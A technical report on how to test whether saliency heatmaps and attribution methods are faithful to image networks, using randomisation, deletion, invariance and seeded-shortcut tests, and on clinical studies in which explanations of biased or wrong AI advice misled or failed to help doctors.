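The developer should test an explanation before any reviewer sees it, because people cannot tell by looking whether a heatmap is true of a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrated this with an edge detector, a simple program that marks the outlines in a picture. The program uses no neural network, yet its output looks much like some popular heatmaps, and the outlines often fall on the object that a person would expect a network to use.

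Most available tests have no agreed pass mark, so the developer should write one down before running a test. It must also be possible for the method to fail the test. Some developers check that the attribution scores add up to the change in the output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to satisfy this condition pass trivially. Shapley values and integrated gradients, for example, would add up correctly even if they divided the total badly among the inputs.

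### Randomising the network

Replacing a network's trained parameters with random numbers destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that describes what it has learned should change. To check this, the developer computes heatmaps for a set of images before and after the replacement. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters one layer after another, starting from the output. They compared the heatmaps using several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 if two heatmaps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

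An explanation passes if the correlation falls to about zero as the network's accuracy falls to chance. The method in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) passed. After randomisation, accuracy on bird photographs fell from 92.0% to 1.5% and the correlation fell from 1 to 0. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that a method called SplitLRP failed, with the correlation staying at about 1.00 after the researchers randomised the last three layers of an image network. A developer who gets such a result should not use the method for safety work, since its heatmaps would look the same whatever those layers had learned.

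In the 2018 study, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap throughout. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, although the correlation between the signed scores and the original ones had dropped to zero. Many heatmaps show only the size of each score, so a reviewer could easily mistake one from a partly random network for one from the trained network. The developer should therefore test the heatmap in the form that reviewers will see.

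Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It memorised the false labels but did no better than guessing on new images. If the new network's heatmaps resemble those of the network trained on the correct labels, the method cannot be explaining how the images relate to their labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images used. Guided BackProp passed the paper's modified version of the test, in which each picture contained several objects and the label depended on only one of them. A developer should therefore use images from the intended application and include some with other conspicuous objects besides the relevant one.

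Systems that match pictures with text allow another quick check, which is to ask for something that is not there. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, describe heatmaps that highlight a dog when the user asks for "cat". These systems represent each word as a direction in a shared mathematical space, and the directions of related words overlap. For methods in which the heatmap depends linearly on the word, the researchers proved that

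heatmap for "cat" = cos θ × heatmap for "dog" + remainder

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Across all pairs of 1,000 common image labels, cos θ averaged 0.59 and was never zero. By their definition, the explanation fails if the heatmap for the absent object is on average at least as strong as the one for the object in the picture.

### Removing what the explanation ranks highest

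In a deletion test, the developer removes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. For example, a network might give a chest X-ray a 0.90 probability of pneumonia. The developer would divide the image into 100 squares and blank out 20 at a time, once in the heatmap's order and once at random.

| Squares removed | Probability, heatmap order | Probability, random order |
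|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The score is the area under each curve, which the developer finds by averaging each pair of neighbouring values, multiplying by the width of the step (0.2) and adding up the results. The heatmap scores 0.2 × (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.175 + 0.125) = 0.33, and the random order scores 0.62. A lower score is better, because removing important squares should make the probability fall quickly. The explanation passes if it scores clearly lower than the random order over many images. If it does not, the regions it highlights affect the network's output no more than regions picked by chance.

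The main objection is that blanking out squares creates images unlike any the network saw in training. The output may fall because the image has become strange rather than because it has lost relevant information. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a clear case of this in a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They removed patches of the scans in four ways and compared Grad-CAM's ranking of the patches with a random order.

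| What replaced the patches | Grad-CAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| A black far darker than anything in the scans | 0.347 | 0.355 |
| The darkest value in the scan | 0.323 | 0.476 |
| A white far brighter than anything in the scans | 0.332 | 0.409 |
| Nothing (the network skips the patches) | 0.336 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM appears almost worthless when tested with black patches, but the same heatmaps do much better than chance when the network skips the patches instead. Grad-CAM's scores barely changed between the two tests, while the scores for the random order changed a great deal. Black patches apparently disrupted the network's processing so much that their location hardly mattered. Skipping is the cleanest way to remove information, but it is practical mainly in transformers, which process an image as separate patches or a text as separate pieces of words.

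The ranking of attribution methods can also depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Back to the Baseline* when they tested over 15 methods on more than 2,000 photographs. They proved that it happens even in a model that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one input has weight 3 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 5. Setting each to zero changes the output by 3 and 5 respectively, so the second input seems more important. Adding the same small amount of noise to each changes the output three times as much for the first input as for the second. A method that ranks inputs by weight therefore does best when the test adds noise, and one that ranks them by weight times value does best when the test sets inputs to zero.

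One proposed remedy is ROAR, introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It removes the top-ranked pixels from all the images and trains a new network on what is left, so the altered images are no longer strange to the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that when pixels were removed in the order given by integrated gradients or Guided BackProp, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone.

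But the network retrained in ROAR can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test is biased by how blurry the heatmaps are. A more basic problem for a safety case is that the retrained network is not the one under assessment. If two inputs carry the same information, the retrained network can use either, even if the original relied entirely on one of them.

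Picard and colleagues instead generate a replacement image for each network, designed so that the network's last internal layer detects nothing in it. This balances removing information with keeping the image natural better than any of the usual replacements, none of which did so well. Another approach is to remove whole objects cleanly. *ConEx* (2026) uses a benchmark called FunnyBirds, in which researchers can remove a bird's beak or tail and see how much the network relied on it. A developer with a simulator could similarly draw the same driver with and without glasses.

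If none of these is possible, the developer should use at least two kinds of replacement, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does, and accept the explanation only if it does better than the random order with each.

### Attention and the direction of influence

A deletion score averages over many parts of the input, so it can hide an error about the most important one. To check for this, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, remove the word or image region with the largest score and see whether the network's confidence rises or falls. If the explanation gave that part a positive score but removing it raises confidence, the explanation has treated evidence against the answer as evidence for it.

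They were mainly interested in attention, the weights some networks use to combine information from different parts of the input. Developers often display these weights as an explanation because the network computes them anyway. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* reports the result as an error rate of 28–48% for raw attention. The tables in the original paper give 28%, 31% and 40% on three data sets, and the following averages by type of network.

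| Explanation | Wrong direction, simpler attention networks | Wrong direction, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

For transformers, raw attention was hardly better than random scores, unsurprisingly, since attention weights are never negative and so cannot mark a region that counts against the answer. Multiplying them by the gradient helped considerably, and the best variant reduced the rate to 21.2%. Even this variant would be a poor basis for telling a clinician that a finding supported a diagnosis.

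The transformers in this study are old, and both answered questions about pictures. The more recent breast MRI study suggests that attention contains some information about which regions matter. When patches were skipped, attention from the last layer scored 0.407 in the deletion test, where lower is better, against 0.512 for a random order. A developer could use attention to find regions that matter, but should then remove each one to find out whether it counts for or against the answer.

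### Shifting or slightly altering the input

Some changes to the data should make no difference to an explanation. Suppose a developer converts a hospital's temperature records from Celsius to kelvin, which adds about 273 to every value. If the developer also adjusts one constant in the network's first layer so that every output stays the same, the explanation should stay the same too.

Some explanation methods can give an input a different score when its units change. One simple method multiplies each input's gradient by its value. If the gradient is 0.02 per degree, a temperature of 37 °C gets a score of 0.74, but the same temperature in kelvin (310) gets 6.2. This could move temperature from the bottom of a ranking of inputs to the top, even though the patient and the network's advice are the same.

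Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran this test on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer to compensate. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp gave the same heatmaps before and after the change, but gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients failed when the baseline was zero, but passed when it was the lowest pixel value, because that baseline moved with the data. When the researchers added a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, integrated gradients failed with every baseline they tried, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap.

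The pass mark for this test can be strict, since any difference beyond rounding error is a fault in the method or its settings. Changing the baseline may correct it. One test is not enough, because Guided BackProp passed this one but failed the randomisation test. An interested party can use tricks of this kind to manipulate explanations without changing any output, so assessors should be able to regenerate the explanations from the network and the data.

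Developers can also add noise to an image, too faint to change the prediction, and compare the heatmaps before and after. If the highest-ranked regions change, a single heatmap is a poor basis for judging that case. Developers can show the range of results, but they should not assume that the explanation method caused the change, because the network itself may respond differently to the two images.

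In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) used adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to fool it. The heatmaps became steadier under noise but changed more in cases where the network's output hardly changed. On pictures of clothing, a measure of this instability rose from 11.0 to 13.1 for plain gradients, and accuracy fell from 89.9% to 79.9%. Smoothing the network's internal activity restored some of the lost stability. A steady heatmap is not necessarily true of the network, since the edge detector's output would also change little under faint noise.

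### Comparing methods and training runs

Another easy check is to explain the same outputs with two unrelated methods. For the weaning network, the developer can rank the inputs with both methods and check each ranking against the consultant's rule that no irrelevant input may appear in the top ten. If only one ranking would lead to rejection, the disagreement matters for safety, even if the rankings are otherwise similar. The developer should then settle it by changing the suspect input and measuring the output.

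Disagreement between two methods does not show which is wrong, and both may have passed the earlier tests. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both had a deletion score of 0.336 but produced noticeably different heatmaps for patients without a lesion. Methods may also disagree because they measure slightly different things, as a plain gradient and a Shapley value do.

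The developer can also keep the same method and vary the network. Training starts from random numbers, so repeating it with a different starting point (a "seed") gives a slightly different network. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, varied the training data instead. They divided the images into several parts, trained a separate network with each part left out, and compared explanations of the same image from a network trained on it and one that was not.

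Fel and colleagues expect the explanations of two networks' decisions to be similar when both networks are right about an image and different when only one is. For images that both get right, they calculate a score of 1 / (1 + d), where d is the average distance between the explanations, so identical explanations score 1. They found that the usual fidelity measures were not enough to identify trustworthy explanations. Networks designed so that a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the output had more consistent explanations at similar accuracy.

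A faithful explanation should reflect real differences between networks, such as those between McDermid and colleagues' two weaning networks. Large differences in explanations between training runs therefore do not necessarily count against the explanation method. If the networks differ, the developer must produce and test the explanation again after retraining.

### Seeding a shortcut

The most direct test is to build a network with a known fault and see whether the explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. From the hand X-rays, the network had to estimate the age of the bones. The researchers added a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead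 of the bones.

The researchers first confirmed that the network had learned the shortcut. They took untagged images that the network had put in another age group, added the tag, and counted how many it then labelled pre-puberty. They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. Then they compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar.

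| Method | Bone age, network uses tag | Bone age, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the network used it, but they also marked it fairly often when the network did not. For the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal heatmap slightly better in the normal network. TCAV, the concept method, gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag when the researchers tested for it. None of the methods reliably revealed a third kind of shortcut, a blurred background.

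Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found the same problem with false alarms in a larger set of controls. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the data. A faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the label.

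All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups, including networks trained without watermarked images. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the heatmap marked that area, while whether the network had learned to associate it with dogs explained at most 3%. The highlighting isn't necessarily false, because a network might detect a useless watermark, for example to discount it. But a reviewer can't use the highlighting to determine whether the network relies on a shortcut.

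A seeded-shortcut test therefore needs a control network, trained on images in which the same cue appears equally often with every label. The explanation method passes if it distinguishes the seeded networks from the controls. If it marks the cue in both, a developer who tested only the seeded network would wrongly conclude that the method works. Dividing the detection rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio that an assessor needs. This ratio covers only the method, so the reviewers who interpret the explanations need a separate test.

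Newer methods have done better in small trials. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how far a prediction depends on an image and how far on the accompanying text. Its method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. If these rates held for other systems, the absence of a flag would be about 3.8 times as likely for a system without a text shortcut as for one with it (a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.262). But the researchers tested only 10 or 15 inputs per group, and counted only cases in which the system had demonstrably followed the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a more demanding test. It trains networks with a shortcut at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%, and checks whether the attributions change in step with the network's reliance on it.

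A seeded test covers only the faults someone thought to seed. The 2022 results show that a method that finds a hospital tag may still miss a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps can confirm a visible shortcut the practitioner already suspects, but are unreliable for finding an unknown one. To confirm a suspicion, the developer needs images that contain the cue and must produce heatmaps for the label associated with it.

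*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may nonetheless reveal unknown shortcuts if the tester compares explanations from networks with and without them. Other methods search for possible shortcuts automatically. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks and tests statistically, over a whole data set, whether networks rank the same blocks differently. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) links a prediction to regions of particular training images, and its method revealed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attributions missed. The developer can then test each possible shortcut by covering it, as with the hospital's mark. The best precaution against unsuspected faults is to seed several quite different faults, chosen from the hazard log,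 and to claim no more than those tests cover.

### Which methods pass now

No recent benchmark has applied all these tests to all the common methods on one network. The table combines the 2017, 2018 and 2022 studies with the two largest 2026 comparisons in this report, which cover breast scans and watermarks. A dash means none of these studies applied that test to that method.

| Method | Randomised parameters | Shifted input | Deletion on breast scans | Seeded shortcut |
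|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Passes | Passes | – | Many false alarms |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Depends on the baseline | – | Many false alarms |
| Guided BackProp | Fails | Passes | – | Many false alarms |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | – | Joint best | – |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | – | – | Joint best | – |
| Raw attention, last layer | – | – | Better than random | – |

Grad-CAM has the best record, but nobody in these studies tried it on the seeded-shortcut test, the one most relevant to a safety claim. The breast MRI network was right on only 57% of test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues do not know whether the ranking would hold for better networks. A developer who wants to use Grad-CAM to look for hospital marks should therefore first seed some marks and check whether Grad-CAM finds them.

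A larger network is unlikely to help. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared how well five kinds of heatmap matched regions that people had marked, such as infected areas of a lung, across 11 image networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters. The larger networks usually did no better, and some accurate networks scored close to zero. A score near zero doesn't prove that the heatmap is false, because the network may have used something outside the marked region. The developer can test this by removing the marked region and checking whether the prediction changes.

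## Cases in which explanations misled expert reviewers

A heatmap can pass technical tests and still mislead the person who reads it. To find out how often this happens, researchers have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice from an AI system, along with explanations, and recorded the clinicians' decisions.

An explanation may fail because it describes the network incorrectly, because it is correct but the reviewer misreads or ignores it, or because it looks so sensible that nobody checks it. A more faithful method would have helped the law students who accepted a biased bail model, since the explanations they saw were false, but it would not help a reviewer who misreads an accurate heatmap.

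### A biased X-ray model

In December 2023 the medical journal JAMA published a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray for each. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause of each patient's condition.

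The clinicians first assessed two patients without help, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They then assessed six patients using AI ratings. For three patients the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap with each rating.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted bones, whose low density is a sign of age, while the accurate model's highlighted relevant parts of the lung.

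| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heatmap | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (the table's figures are rounded). The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm, had no effect or recovered more than half of the loss. But they did not restore accuracy to the baseline, since even the favourable end of the heatmap group's own interval was 4.9 points below it.

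The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. In one published example, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap marked areas outside the lungs.

The heatmaps in this trial seem to have accurately shown what the biased models relied on, since bones show signs of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the fault to be obvious and had expected participants to notice it. They may have missed it partly because 66.7% of them were unaware that an AI model could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A clinician who doesn't know that a network can detect age in an X-ray may see highlighted ribs and assume that the network has found something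 medically relevant there. Others may have ignored the heatmap. The accuracy figures do not distinguish between these possibilities.

The trial is strong evidence against a claim developers might make in a safety case: that clinicians will catch the network's errors because they see a heatmap. It is weaker evidence about reviews before approval. The participants had to diagnose patients, not judge whether the model was sound, and each saw only three biased predictions. A radiologist asked only to look for faults in 40 heatmaps might well notice the bones. However, the participants took an online survey, and Rohan Khera and colleagues, in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, expect the time pressure of ordinary practice to make such errors worse.

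The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much bias would cancel out the model's benefit. Suppose the model is biased for a share p of patients and accurate for the rest. With heatmaps, the average change in accuracy would be

4.4 × (1 − p) − 9.1 × p

which is zero when p is about 0.33. If the model were biased for 10% of patients, average accuracy would rise by about 3 points while that 10% received much worse diagnoses. A hospital that monitored only the average would conclude that the system was helping.

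### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where doctors looked when an AI system gave dangerous advice. Nineteen intensive-care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room contained a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse.

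The physicians prescribed intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They could change their prescriptions after seeing the doses that the AI system supposedly recommended. The researchers had invented the six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

Each recommendation came with four explanations on the same large screen: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, its predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training cases.

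The physicians' eyes fixated on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to establish whether this difference was real.

The physicians in this case rejected unsafe advice significantly more often than safe advice, although the case is often grouped with those in which explanations misled people. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from the safe ones by only 0.04. They seem to have relied on their own knowledge of reasonable doses. Nagendran and colleagues deliberately chose extreme doses, and a moderately wrong dose would have been harder to recognise.

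The explanations could not have helped the physicians tell safe advice from unsafe advice, because for a given patient they were identical in both cases. Their likelihood ratio, in the terms used earlier, was exactly 1. Nagendran and colleagues kept them the same to avoid adding experimental groups, and list this as a limitation. The study suggests that alarmed doctors do not turn to the explanations for help, but it can't show whether they would notice a bad one.

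Afterwards, the physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at an average of 3.2 out of 4. The ratings for each type of explanation did not correlate with how much the physicians had looked at it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), an earlier and larger experiment by the same team, found a similar mismatch among 86 intensive-care doctors. Doctors who saw a recommendation prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw none. When the recommendation came with a ranking of its inputs, the difference was 85. The doctors' opinions of the ranking did not predict whether they followed the advice, and several commented that the inputs it listed were not physiologically plausible. A survey in which experts rate explanations as useful therefore does not show that the explanations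 affected any decision.

Both papers cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which good and poor explanations made advice more influential by about the same amount. People may treat any explanation as a sign that the advice is sound.

### Shuffled explanations of insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that paired a deep network's real advice with false explanations. The network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Each explanation lists up to ten items, with a score for how far each one raised or lowered the recommended dose.

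In the main study, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the network's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers measured how far each dose was from the one a panel of three specialists chose.

| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
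| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation changed the accuracy measure from 1.01 to 0.89, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gain in accuracy over clinicians working alone was statistically significant, mainly because of the four junior clinicians.

For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations by pairing items with scores at random, so that the score for a recent blood glucose reading might appear beside the patient's age. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to describe a rare but plausible situation. The clinicians still saw the network's recommended doses, and nobody told them that the explanations were false.

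When the explanations were shuffled, the benefit of the system shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians were especially likely to do worse. The shuffling probably caused this, since it was the main change. But the test was small, and the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who sensibly lost confidence in the system after seeing that the reasons were nonsense would have lowered the score. The result does not show how many clinicians noticed the problem. Realistic unfaithful explanations would also tend to look more sensible than shuffled ones, and so be harder to notice.

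The system's genuine explanations raise a different concern. The first version often contradicted medical knowledge, so three specialists helped the engineers to add rules. In simplified form, the software now looks for the scores that minimise

mismatch with the network's outputs + λ × violation of the medical rules

where λ controls how strongly the rules count. A larger λ makes the software accept a worse match with the network in return for scores that doctors find reasonable.

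In one of the paper's examples, a patient's lunchtime dose had fallen from 6 units to 3, and the patient's blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the next recommended dose. The specialists considered this wrong, and in the revised explanation the combination raised the dose. With rules of this kind, experts judged 74.3% of explanation items completely correct, up from 52.5%.

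He and colleagues call this an improvement in correctness, but the experts judged plausibility, meaning whether the items agreed with medical knowledge. If the network did lower the dose in response to that combination, the original explanation had exposed a dangerous fault and the new rule concealed it. An assessor should ask the developer to change the two readings and see which way the recommended dose moves. This matters in practice because Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used the system since December 2022.

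### Agreement with wrong predictions

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, reports that clinicians showed 86% compliance with predictions "even on deliberately misclassified cases", where researchers knew the predictions were wrong. The original study describes this figure differently.

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, about past COVID-19 patients. Software had predicted whether each patient should stay in hospital or go home. Each clinician reviewed ten cases, five with correct predictions and five with wrong ones, and knew that some of the predictions were wrong. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, correct and wrong combined.

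The original figures still limit how often the clinicians could have agreed with wrong predictions. The ten clinicians made 100 judgements, 50 of them on wrong predictions, and agreed 86 times. Even if they agreed with all 50 correct predictions, the other 36 agreements were with wrong ones, a rate of 72%. The true rate therefore lies between 72% and 100%, which is alarming even at the lower end.

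The cause is less clear. The study had no group without explanations, so the clinicians might have agreed just as often if they had seen only the predictions. The study also counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Two clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggested that the patients with wrong predictions were harder to classify and often borderline. Accepting a doubtful prediction about a borderline patient is less serious than missing an obvious error.

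For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations: SHAP scores, a small decision tree and a diagram from a Bayesian network, a kind of model that people can read directly. None of the underlying models was a deep network. Fidelity was high, as the SHAP scores agreed with the output they explained in all 50 cases and the decision tree in 48. The explanations evidently gave sensible reasons for wrong predictions, and the clinicians could not examine the patients to check. They preferred the SHAP scores overall, but the two who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on them, against more than 30 on the decision tree, so people may examine an explanation less when they find it easy.

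### What studies of clinicians usually measure

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Most results were favourable, but only six studies explicitly tested safety, defined here as whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions uncritically.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
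|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two positive safety results came from systems designed to make clinicians compare cases or consider opposing arguments. In the study with a mixed result, explanations made six clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. The study that found no effect tested coloured heatmaps on 16 orthopaedists. In one of the studies with a negative result, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer cases became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed.

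The other negative result comes from Bergomi and colleagues' study, which had no comparison group and so cannot show that explanations made anything worse. A stricter count would exclude it, leaving five safety tests, one of them negative. Five tests are too few to estimate how often explanations mislead clinicians, or to support a general claim that explanations protect patients.

The 51 studies were also mostly small, with a median of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. They put every study with fewer than ten clinicians in the high-risk group, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

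If a study measures trust using only sound predictions, the rise in trust it records may just be reassurance, and a larger sample would not solve this problem.

Two larger studies in the review suggest that heatmaps add little protection against errors. In one, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed in response to the explanations, 31% were changed for the worse or were otherwise incorrect. In the other study, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions. The review's main count excludes this experiment because the researchers had made the explanations by hand.

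### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray networks

Explanations have also exposed serious faults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks had learned.

The training data made shortcuts easy to learn. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from scientific publications and websites, while more than 112,000 X-rays of other patients came from a single US hospital. So any consistent difference between the two sources, even in the style of the lettering, predicted the label. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish hospital region.

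The researchers then made heatmaps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the markers that identify the left or right side of the body, arrows and other annotations, or the edges of the image. They also trained a generative network to alter X-rays from one group until they resembled the other. The network changed the lungs, but it also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the borders.

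The team tested these suspicions by editing images. When they swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, the networks' outputs shifted towards the group each marker came from. This shift was significantly larger than the one from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

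DeGrave and colleagues had several advantages over the clinicians in the JAMA trial. The loss of accuracy gave them reason to suspect the networks, and their task was to find out what the networks used, not to diagnose a patient. They could look at many images and compare two methods. Most importantly, they treated the heatmaps as suggestions to test, and used the random patches as a control.

The test on Spanish X-rays had already revealed that the networks were unreliable, and the explanations helped to identify why, so the case does not show that heatmaps alone would have been enough. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a test at another hospital may miss shortcuts that work in both places. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets, and either might be linked to COVID-19 in both.

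Other researchers have relied on heatmaps alone. *Densely attention mechanism based network for COVID-19 detection in chest X-rays* presents maps of the regions its network emphasises as verification that the network does not rely on inappropriate parts of the image. The network may be sound, but DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps also highlighted the lungs in some images, and their networks still relied on side markers.

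The choice of explanation method can also determine whether a reviewer becomes suspicious. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas. More detailed maps of the same network highlighted similar areas but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, which the researchers considered possible signs of shortcuts. A reviewer who received only the Grad-CAM maps could easily have missed these objects.

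### Causes, experiments and real use

The four main cases failed in different ways, and only the insulin test involved an explanation that was clearly false of a working network.

| Case | Was the explanation true of the system? | Likely problem | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased X-ray models | Apparently | Clinicians misread or ignored it | Online experiment |
| Unsafe sepsis doses | No real system produced the advice | It was the same for safe and unsafe advice | Simulated bedside |
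| Shuffled insulin explanations | No | False reasons accompanied real advice | Experiment with a system in hospital use |
| COVID-19 admissions | It closely matched the outputs | Clinicians accepted plausible reasons they could not check | Questionnaire about past patients |

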